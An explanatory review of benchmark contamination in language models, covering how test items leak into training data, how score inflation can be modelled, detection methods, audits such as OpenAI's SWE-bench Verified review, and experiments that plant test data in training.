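# Benchmark contamination as an argument for discounting AI capability gains

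## What the contamination argument claims

Benchmark contamination occurs when a benchmark's test problems, their answers or close equivalents appear in an AI model's training data. This matters because claims that AI is improving often rely on benchmark scores. A model trained on the test problems can answer some of them from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar problems. Skeptics argue that memorization also accounts for part of the rise in scores from one model to the next.

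A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the classic recipe as splitting data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do anything they like with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. The ranking is meaningful only if the test set stays out of training.

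That separation is hard to keep with large language models. A model's training corpus is all the text and code it learns from, in every stage. Developers first pretrain the model on text that can run to trillions of words and comes largely from the web, where the test set is often available too. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of worked examples and graded tasks.

### How test problems get into training data

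The simplest way for benchmark problems to get into training data is through a web crawl. Benchmark authors publish the problems on code-hosting sites such as GitHub, other people copy them, and a crawler collects the files. *The evolving landscape of LLM evaluation* points out that newer models train on more recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their training data includes the test data unless developers filter it out.

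Test material can also reach training data without the original benchmark file. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which keep a problem's structure but change its surface details. It also lists fine-tuning sets that contain benchmark-like questions and answers, and developers who deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. Even an access-restricted benchmark can leak when someone merges datasets or trains a new model on an older model's outputs, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Many developers now also use models to rewrite existing text into more training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can unintentionally produce reworded test problems in bulk.

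The material that arrives by these routes varies a good deal. Some of it consists of exact duplicates, which are word-for-word copies of test problems. As an example, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one problem from the Python benchmark HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, including a typo from the original.

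A semantic duplicate of a test problem has the same content in different words or code. Spiesberger and colleagues' criterion is roughly that learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test problem. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. They found a function for the same job in the training corpus of the open model Olmo 3. The benchmark's solution uses a stack and the training example uses recursion, so a search for matching strings would miss the pair, but learning one teaches a model what it needs for the other. In an earlier text of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), they observe that such duplicates can arise without a leak, when people independently invent the same exercise.

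Training on the test task means training on problems of the same kind as the test without using the test problems themselves. The phrase comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their examples include adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They say this "is not a malpractice". Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, use a wider definition of contamination that includes training on examples from the same distribution as the test, as when a developer trains on one random half of a benchmark and tests on the other. Anyone who adopts that definition will find far more contamination, and will discount scores for a practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

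### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Test items or their duplicates are in the training corpora.
2. Exposure to them raises a model's benchmark score.
3. The rise does not carry over to new problems of the kind the benchmark is supposed to represent.
4. Exposure has grown from one model generation to the next.
5. So part of the measured gain between generations is not a gain in capability.

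The third premise depends most on the kind of duplicate. A model may learn only an answer from an exact duplicate, but it may learn a method from a semantic duplicate, and training is meant to teach methods through examples. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore examine how far the benefit spreads. They use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on duplicates of some test items also improves performance on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. Their experiments showed this pattern in some cases but not in others.

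Skeptics often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The first three premises justify discounting a single score. A model that scores 70%, for example, might score only 60% without contamination. But a gain is the difference between two scores, and if both models had the same exposure, both scores are too high, which does not necessarily inflate the gain. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) makes a similar point about rankings. If all models have memorized a benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their order stays the same, so only unequal exposure can change the ranking.

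Spiesberger and colleagues expect training corpora to include more test items as they grow, unless filtering keeps pace. They note that corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides some direct evidence of growing exposure from a test of two consecutive models from the Chinese lab Moonshot, using command-line tasks whose grading rules are partly hidden. While solving 9 of the 63 tasks, the newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, produced text stating what appeared to be hidden rules. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

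But exposure does not necessarily grow over time, and it seems to depend on the developer at least as much as on the release date. The same work recovered 96% of HumanEval's problems, with their reference solutions, from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 9% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, both 2026 models.

### What exposure does to a measured gain

A small formula shows how the premises interact. Let t be a model's accuracy without exposure, c the share of test items to which it had exposure, and m the chance that exposure turns a failure into a success. Without exposure the model fails on a share 1 − t of the items. If leaks fall evenly on easy and hard items, a share c of those failures concerns exposed items, and exposure rescues a fraction m of them. The score S is then

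S = t + c·m·(1 − t).

Chai and colleagues use a close variant of this, a score that averages accuracy on clean and contaminated items, weighted by the number of each. In one simulation they assume 50% accuracy on clean items and 90% on contaminated ones, which corresponds to m = 0.8 here.

The numbers in the table are assumed, not measured. In every row, m is 0.5, the older model's accuracy without exposure is 30%, and the newer model's is 60%, so the true gain is 30 points.

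| Exposed share c, older → newer | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.4 | 33.5% | 68% | 34.5 points |
| 0.1 → 0.175 | 33.5% | 63.5% | 30 points |
| 0.4 → 0.4 | 44% | 68% | 24 points |

In the top row, exposure has quadrupled and contamination accounts for 4.5 of the 34.5 points, about an eighth of the measured gain. In the bottom row, exposure is equal and contamination makes the measured gain *smaller* than the true gain. This is because the weaker model would otherwise fail more items, so memorization raises its score more. When c and m are the same for both models, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − c·m, which is 0.8 here.

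The middle row is the break-even point, and it shows that the fourth premise needs more than some growth in exposure. Contamination inflates the gain only if the product c·m grows by a larger factor than the one by which the share of failures shrinks. In this example, failures fall from 70% to 40%, so c·m has to grow by a factor of more than 1.75.

A rise in m can also inflate the measured gain. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that larger models can memorize more text verbatim, so a newer model may benefit more from the same leak. If c is 0.4 for both models but m rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the true gain of 30 points appears as 32.4.

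The formula also limits how much contamination can explain. Suppose the newer model were no better than the older one, with t still at 30%. With m at 0.5, a leak of the entire test set would raise its score to 65%, short of the 68% in the table. With 40% of the items exposed, even perfect recall would give only 58%. For contamination to explain the whole gain, c·m would have to be about 0.54. That would happen, for instance, if the model had seen roughly three quarters of the items and exposure let it correctly answer roughly three quarters of those it would otherwise have failed.

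Two of the simplifications matter, and they bias the formula's estimate in opposite directions. First, easy items probably leak more often than hard ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy items are more likely to turn up in training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found more semantic duplicates for easier competition problems. A capable model would have solved many of those items anyway, so the inflation is smaller than the formula gives. Second, the formula counts the benefit of exposure only on the exposed items. If practice on them also helps with similar items in the same benchmark, the inflation is larger.

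### Who holds which version

The argument became prominent with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had advertised the model's results on professional exams, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied with a commentary, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They cited Horace He's observation that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. The model's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different points in that year, and the model regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. When given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

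Ten problems from each side of the training cutoff is a tiny sample, but such a sharp drop at the cutoff is hard to explain by the problems getting harder. They also criticized OpenAI's check for leaks, which searched the training data for 50-character pieces of each test question. That check would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed.

This evidence supported a narrower claim than the one people later used it for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out that the Codeforces result OpenAI published, on which GPT-4 did very badly, came from recent problems, so memorization had not inflated it. They had no dated questions for the other exams and could only say that contamination was likely. They also compared GPT-4's performance on old and new problems, not GPT-4 with its predecessor, so their argument was about the level of a score and not the improvement between models.

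The weak version of the argument holds that exposure accounts for an unknown part of the gains. Spiesberger and colleagues are its clearest proponents. They hypothesize that rising scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect rising contamination by semantic duplicates. They worry that readers will take this as a debunking, and write that their results suggest that gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". Esposito and Zhang express a similar view in a model where a score is the sum of true quality, a systematic bias and noise. Contamination contributes to the bias, and when the bias changes over time, apparent progress diverges from actual progress. They add that this does not make scores useless.

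The strong version holds that most or all of a gain comes from exposure to the test material, and that the scores are no longer evidence of progress. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts this most starkly, though explicitly as a fear, in the sentence "The state of the art is an illusion". More often the strong version concerns a single benchmark or a single model. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI rejected a software repair test that it had introduced itself, calling it "increasingly contaminated". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, generalizes from that case to public coding benchmarks, arguing that their scores measure exposure as much as capability once the problems have been online long enough.

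*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* supports the strong version for some models and undercuts it for others. When it gave no credit for any problem that a model could recite, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost an average of 16.6 points over 20 benchmarks and fell from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost an average of 1.5 points.

### Training for the test as a legitimate aim

One reply accepts most of the premises but denies that anything is wrong. Developers want models that do useful work, and training on the tasks people bring is a sensible way to build them. If benchmark scores also rise, that is a welcome side effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take this view of training on the test task, but they object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

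The researchers compared 56 base models (models before instruction tuning) from before and after November 2023, at equal pretraining compute. The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

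The cause is more likely practice with the question format than memorized test items. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers recast the same questions as lettered multiple choice. Because the comparison held compute fixed, it removes only the newer models' apparent advantage in efficiency. The gains that came with more compute remained after the fine-tuning.

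The reply is weakest for exact duplicates, since hardly anyone needs a model to solve HumanEval's problems again. It is a serious reply for semantic duplicates and task practice. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a "fundamental objection" and accept it as valid, because models may be useful even if their generalization is largely shallow. They answer that developers should then say that their scores no longer come from a strict separation of training and test data, and that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of problems may not mean a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

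How much training on similar questions matters depends on how closely the work resembles the test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that professional exams closely resemble professional work. They argued that bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work, so practice questions in the training data can inflate estimates of a model's usefulness even when no test question has leaked. A model has much less to draw on when it has to analyze the consequences of a new judicial decision.

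## Searching for leaked test items in training data and models

The argument's first premise is that training corpora contain test items or duplicates of them. Researchers who have a corpus can search it, but most have only the finished model and must test it for traces of the items. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that developers choose their training data and often keep it private, while benchmark authors often publish their test sets.

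### Searching the corpus

The simplest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used such a search in *OLMo-Detect* to find texts that the open model OLMo 2 had not seen. They indexed the model's whole training corpus, split each candidate text into its overlapping 13-grams, and computed the share that occurred in the index. They counted a text as unseen if the share was below 20%. An earlier dataset had used a cutoff of 80%, so whether a text counts as leaked can depend on the cutoff.

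N-gram searches produce false positives when a test item and a training document draw on the same source. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will flag it in any corpus that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers never leaked. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) give this example of the method's high false-positive rate in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. For arXiv papers and for mathematical proofs and code, Shi, Xiang and colleagues found no candidate that passed their filter.

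The method also misses rewordings. Changing one word breaks every 13-gram that contains it, so changing every thirteenth word leaves no match at all.

Searching by embedding similarity can catch reworded items. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers embed the test items and the training examples, retrieve the training examples closest to each item, and then judge which of them are real duplicates. They have to judge because two problems about prime numbers may have similar lists even though solving one doesn't help with the other. The number of duplicates they report therefore depends on how strict the judge is. Embedding a corpus of trillions of words also takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues screened all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of its pretraining data, and found high rates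 of semantic duplicates.

### Testing the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so unusually high values suggest that a text was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Min-K% Prob. It averages the log probabilities of the least probable 20% of tokens and classes the text as training data if the average is above a threshold. The reasoning is that a text outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, and a training text contains fewer. The test requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

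Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events. They compared 394 old articles, which the models had probably trained on, with 394 articles from 2023 or later, which could not have been in the models' training data. The average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

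Even that modest figure may be too high, because old and new articles differ in vocabulary as well as in whether the model saw them. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets from this literature with a classifier that only counts words, without access to a language model. The supposedly seen and unseen texts differed strongly in every dataset that researchers had assembled after a model's release. Shi, Xiang and colleagues therefore matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. The best of the 18 methods they tested had an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% Prob had 0.66. Curated math problems, including some from GSM8K, were considerably easier to detect than other text.

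*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. Pretraining typically uses each text only once, among a huge number of others, which leaves little trace. Texts outside the training data also overlap so much with those in it that the distinction between them is fuzzy.

There is also no way to tell how often these tests raise a false alarm, because that would require comparable texts that the model has certainly not seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of such texts, researchers cannot evaluate any test of this kind, including better ones invented later.

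Oren and colleagues test whether a model was trained on a whole benchmark by comparing the probability it assigns to the published order of the problems with the probability it assigns to other orders. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that never saw the benchmark file should assign it no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which problem follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

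1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive problems (they used 50 blocks).
2. Compute the log-probability that the model gives each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the problems within each block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the published-order value, and run a statistical test of whether the differences are above zero on average.

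The shuffled versions serve as the unseen texts that other likelihood tests lack. They contain the same problems as the original, so differences in topic, date or difficulty cannot cause a false alarm. A simpler version of the test ranks the published order among shuffles of the whole file. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to land at any rank, so a researcher who treats a top-5% rank as proof of a leak will wrongly flag at most 5% of clean benchmarks. This bound on false positives holds approximately for the version with blocks.

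The guarantee fails if the order of the problems is not arbitrary, for example if a file numbers them. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's test files had a non-arbitrary order. They advise benchmark authors to shuffle their problems before release and to say that they did.

To find out how many leaks the test catches, the researchers planted ten test sets in the training corpus of a small model. The test detected all seven that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. The test also misses reworded problems and problems that people have copied one at a time into blog posts, since those copies don't preserve the test set's order, which the method relies on.

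Oren and colleagues found little evidence of leaks across eight benchmarks in existing models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and got positive results on four of them for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, at a significance level of 0.001. The findings are compatible because the benchmarks were different.

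### Asking the model to complete a test item

A more direct method is to show a model part of a test item and ask for the rest. This works on closed models because it needs only ordinary access. A long word-for-word completion is hard to explain unless the model has seen the item before. But Oren and colleagues note that the method detects only strong memorization and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. A model may have learned from an item it cannot reproduce, and it may correctly guess a short missing piece it never saw.

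The March 2026 audit of MMLU, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had difficulty distinguishing memorization from guessing. The researchers took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked the model to supply it. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They compared the single-word results with the odds of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. That baseline is very low, because a competent reader can often fill such a gap from context. A better comparison would have used new questions that the models could not have seen. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is stronger evidence of contamination, though some options are predictable from the others.

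The researchers had no access to the training corpora, so they also searched the web for the questions. They flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its 8-grams. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, which measures how much of the test was online, not how much any model trained on. They calculated, rather than measured, an "estimated performance gain" from contamination of about 4 points by multiplying the models' accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4.

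In a third experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the new version described key terms indirectly instead of naming them. An indirect description can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. There are also signs of errors. The average drop is 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject but 7.0 in the breakdown by model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to an unusual form of memorization, but a fault in how they collected its answers seems more likely. The audit is decent evidence that MMLU questions are easy to find online and that models can recite parts of some of them, but poor evidence of how much to subtract from a score.

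### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible.

One of these signs came from a task in Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, so a good solution could fail because it used a different name for the parameter. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter that had perhaps been added around Django 4.1, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for the new behavior. This information came from Django's release notes, so the model could have learned it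 without seeing the benchmark file. Knowing the release notes is useful when working with Django, but here it made up for a defect in the test.

OpenAI then searched for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns, in which it could adapt its prompts to what it had obtained so far and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each response contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

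All three models reproduced some fixes or task texts. Given a snippet of the task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a Django fix had added to the login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and details of the task description. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement.

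These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the solutions. But a questioner with access to the answer and 15 turns to extract it may elicit details that a model would not recall while fixing a bug. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, or how many points contamination added to any model's score.

The audit's other main finding, that some benchmark tasks are flawed, does not depend on leakage. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Such flaws lower the scores of models that have not seen the solutions.

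Memory helps most on the flawed tasks. About 82 of the 138 tasks are flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark. If a model without leaked knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for legitimate gains. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as that six-month rise. This does not show that leaks caused the whole rise, because OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 the model solved from memory or how many earlier models had solved.

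### Two disclosures from July 2026

In July 2026, developers of two new models disclosed leaks of their own. One of the models was Soofi S, an open German-English model from a German research consortium. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately added reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, a form of training on the test task. One of those benchmarks, GPQA, is a set of difficult science questions with no training set. All its questions are in a single file group, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included reworded GPQA test questions in English and machine-translated German. Some of these questions came from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which the consortium reported scores.

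The training run showed no sign of the leak. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 over the later part of training, a smaller gain than, for example, the 18.3 points on HumanEval. Outsiders found the leaked questions only because the consortium had published the dataset.

The rise of 11.1 points doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone, because the model was also improving on other benchmarks at the time. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, is more informative. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It led by only 1.1 points on the science and math questions of MMLU and trailed by 0.2 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. This suggests that exposure produced much of the GPQA lead, but it isn't conclusive,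 because Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of competition math problems for which no one has reported a leak. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results, and the rankings stayed the same.

The other model was Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on July 8, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. SpaceXAI had trained it jointly with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. It added that "the exact impact is unclear" and left the CursorBench score out of the announcement. As with Django's release notes, the disclosed leak involved material behind the benchmark, not the test items themselves.

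### Keeping test items out of the training data

Developers usually defend against contamination with n-gram decontamination: before training, they search the data for n-grams that also appear in benchmarks and delete the matches. This removes exact duplicates well if the software works and the developer checks for the right benchmarks. Oren and colleagues cite cases where bugs let test sets through and where developers checked for only some benchmarks.

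The filter misses reworded test items for the same reason that the search does. After the GPQA incident, Droste and colleagues began to screen their training data for n-gram overlap with all their test sets, but this screen would probably have missed the leaked questions, which were paraphrases and machine translations. A looser n-gram threshold would catch some light rewordings but would also delete more uncontaminated text. Droste and colleagues also added a more relevant safeguard. They now check each dataset against a list, based on its original publication, of the parts that are safe to train on.

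Benchmark authors can make filtering easier by putting a canary string in their files. This is a long random sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else, so developers can delete every document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. But the string doesn't help if someone copies a problem without it, and it can't keep problems out of training data unless developers filter for it.

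Authors can also release a benchmark in a password-protected archive, which stops web crawlers from reading the contents. The protection ends if a user unpacks the archive and posts the problems elsewhere. OpenAI recommends both measures. Neither would have prevented the `edit_only` case, because Django's release notes were public independently of the benchmark.

### From a detected leak to a discount

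A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, and tests on the model miss reworded items and items that appeared only once or twice. Later training can also hide contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning weakened the traces that detectors rely on, while scores stayed inflated.

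A positive result establishes that a model was exposed to test items, but not how much this affected its score. In the formula S = t + c·m·(1 − t), detection can at best estimate c, the share of items the model was exposed to, and not m, the chance that exposure turns a failure into a success. Estimates of c can also vary widely with the method. The MMLU audit flagged 13.8% of its questions by web search and 72.5% by asking models to fill gaps. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and m is 0.5, those shares would imply an inflation of 2.8 points or 14.5 points. But m could be close to zero for a question that the model saw once among trillions of words.

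Discounting a gain also requires estimates of c and m for the older and the newer model. OpenAI's audit did not compare successive generations of models, so it cannot show whether exposure had grown. The cleanest way to measure m is to train two copies of a model, one with the test items and one without, and compare their scores.

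## Experiments that plant test data in training

As with Soofi S, a rise in a model's score after a leak doesn't show how much the leak added. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. (The developers have since fixed the error.) Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, probably because of the leak. But it had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the researchers found no duplicates, so part of the later rise might have happened without the leak.

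Comparing a model's scores on leaked and unleaked items can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) mentions difficulty, format and popularity. To measure how much exposure itself changes a score, researchers have to control what the model sees in training. They can train one copy of a model with the test items and one without, or they can choose at random which items to plant and compare one model's scores on the planted and withheld items.

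### Copies in the pretraining data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies. The models were tiny, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

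With up to 10 copies of the test data in training, scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum. One hundred copies is a large amount, about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training corpus and a fifth of the smallest model's.

None of the gain carried over to altered problems. The researchers made one version of the problems with new wording and the same numbers, and another with new numbers and the same wording. Accuracy on both versions was 0.04% or lower at every reported dose. The contaminated models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. But the uncontaminated models also solved almost none of the altered problems, so models this small may be unable to learn competition mathematics from any number of worked solutions.

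Models also reproduced memorized solutions less reliably when their output was more random. A language model usually chooses each token with some randomness, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The drop was largest for long solutions, because a model reciting from memory can go wrong at every token. For example, if it has a 99% chance of choosing each memorized token, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

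Much less contamination is enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests, since the model only has to rate the right option above the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided them into groups. They planted some groups in the pretraining data, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times, and withheld a group of 10,000 questions. The table gives the accuracy of four models on the planted questions and on the withheld ones.

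| Parameters | Withheld | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions turned about 10% of the smallest model's failures into successes and 32% of the largest model's. The share of failures turned into successes is m in the score formula. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions was only about 0.003% of the training data.

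### How models forget a leak

The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by a well-known rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers now often train on at least ten times as much text, and Bordt and colleagues found that this weakens the exposure effect. With 12 copies of each question in the training data, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text. At 15 times the recommended amount, the researchers could no longer detect a gain.

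In another run, the researchers planted the questions early in training and then continued with clean text. After the model had read five times the recommended amount of new text, even 144 copies no longer raised its score. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the effect on the model's predictions remained, so new text seems important for forgetting. The effect also faded, though less completely, in OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. Planting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining raised its scores by an average of 17 points, and 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

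Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MATH. Extra training on new text made uncontaminated models better at predicting the test solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse at it.

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, partly explains why models forget earlier training data. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ, so the direct contribution of any earlier step fades exponentially. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of that contribution remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found in experiments that models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. They therefore used the calculation as a cautious estimate for models too large to experiment on, and concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of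 its training data.

The calculation is much less reassuring about the other 90%. They also found that models remember questions best when the copies are spread evenly through training, which is how copies from many websites would probably be distributed. A leak in the fine-tuning data, like Olmo 3's ZebraLogic puzzles, comes so late that the model has little time to forget it.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

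These pretraining experiments used exact duplicates, which developers try to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues studied how common semantic duplicates are in a real corpus and how they affect scores. For each test problem, they took the 100 most similar texts from each of five Olmo 3 datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether any was a duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of 468 Codeforces problems. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs.

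How alarming this is depends on what counts as a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 43% of the confirmed MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but could be solved with the same algorithm. Only 15% and 2%, respectively, were near-verbatim restatements. One MBPP problem, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. A programmer who can solve the second problem still has to notice that counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first into the second, and most people would call that applying a textbook algorithm.

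The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the benchmark leaked in the ordinary sense. By the researchers' own definition, it is probably too low, because they searched only a small sample of the pretraining data. In a check against human labels, the judge also missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

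The largest effects appeared on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark whose 250 murder mysteries are long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries, together with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% with both exact and semantic duplicates. Scores on another mystery benchmark, True Detective, did not improve, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there throughout, so this is weak evidence that the gains did not carry over.

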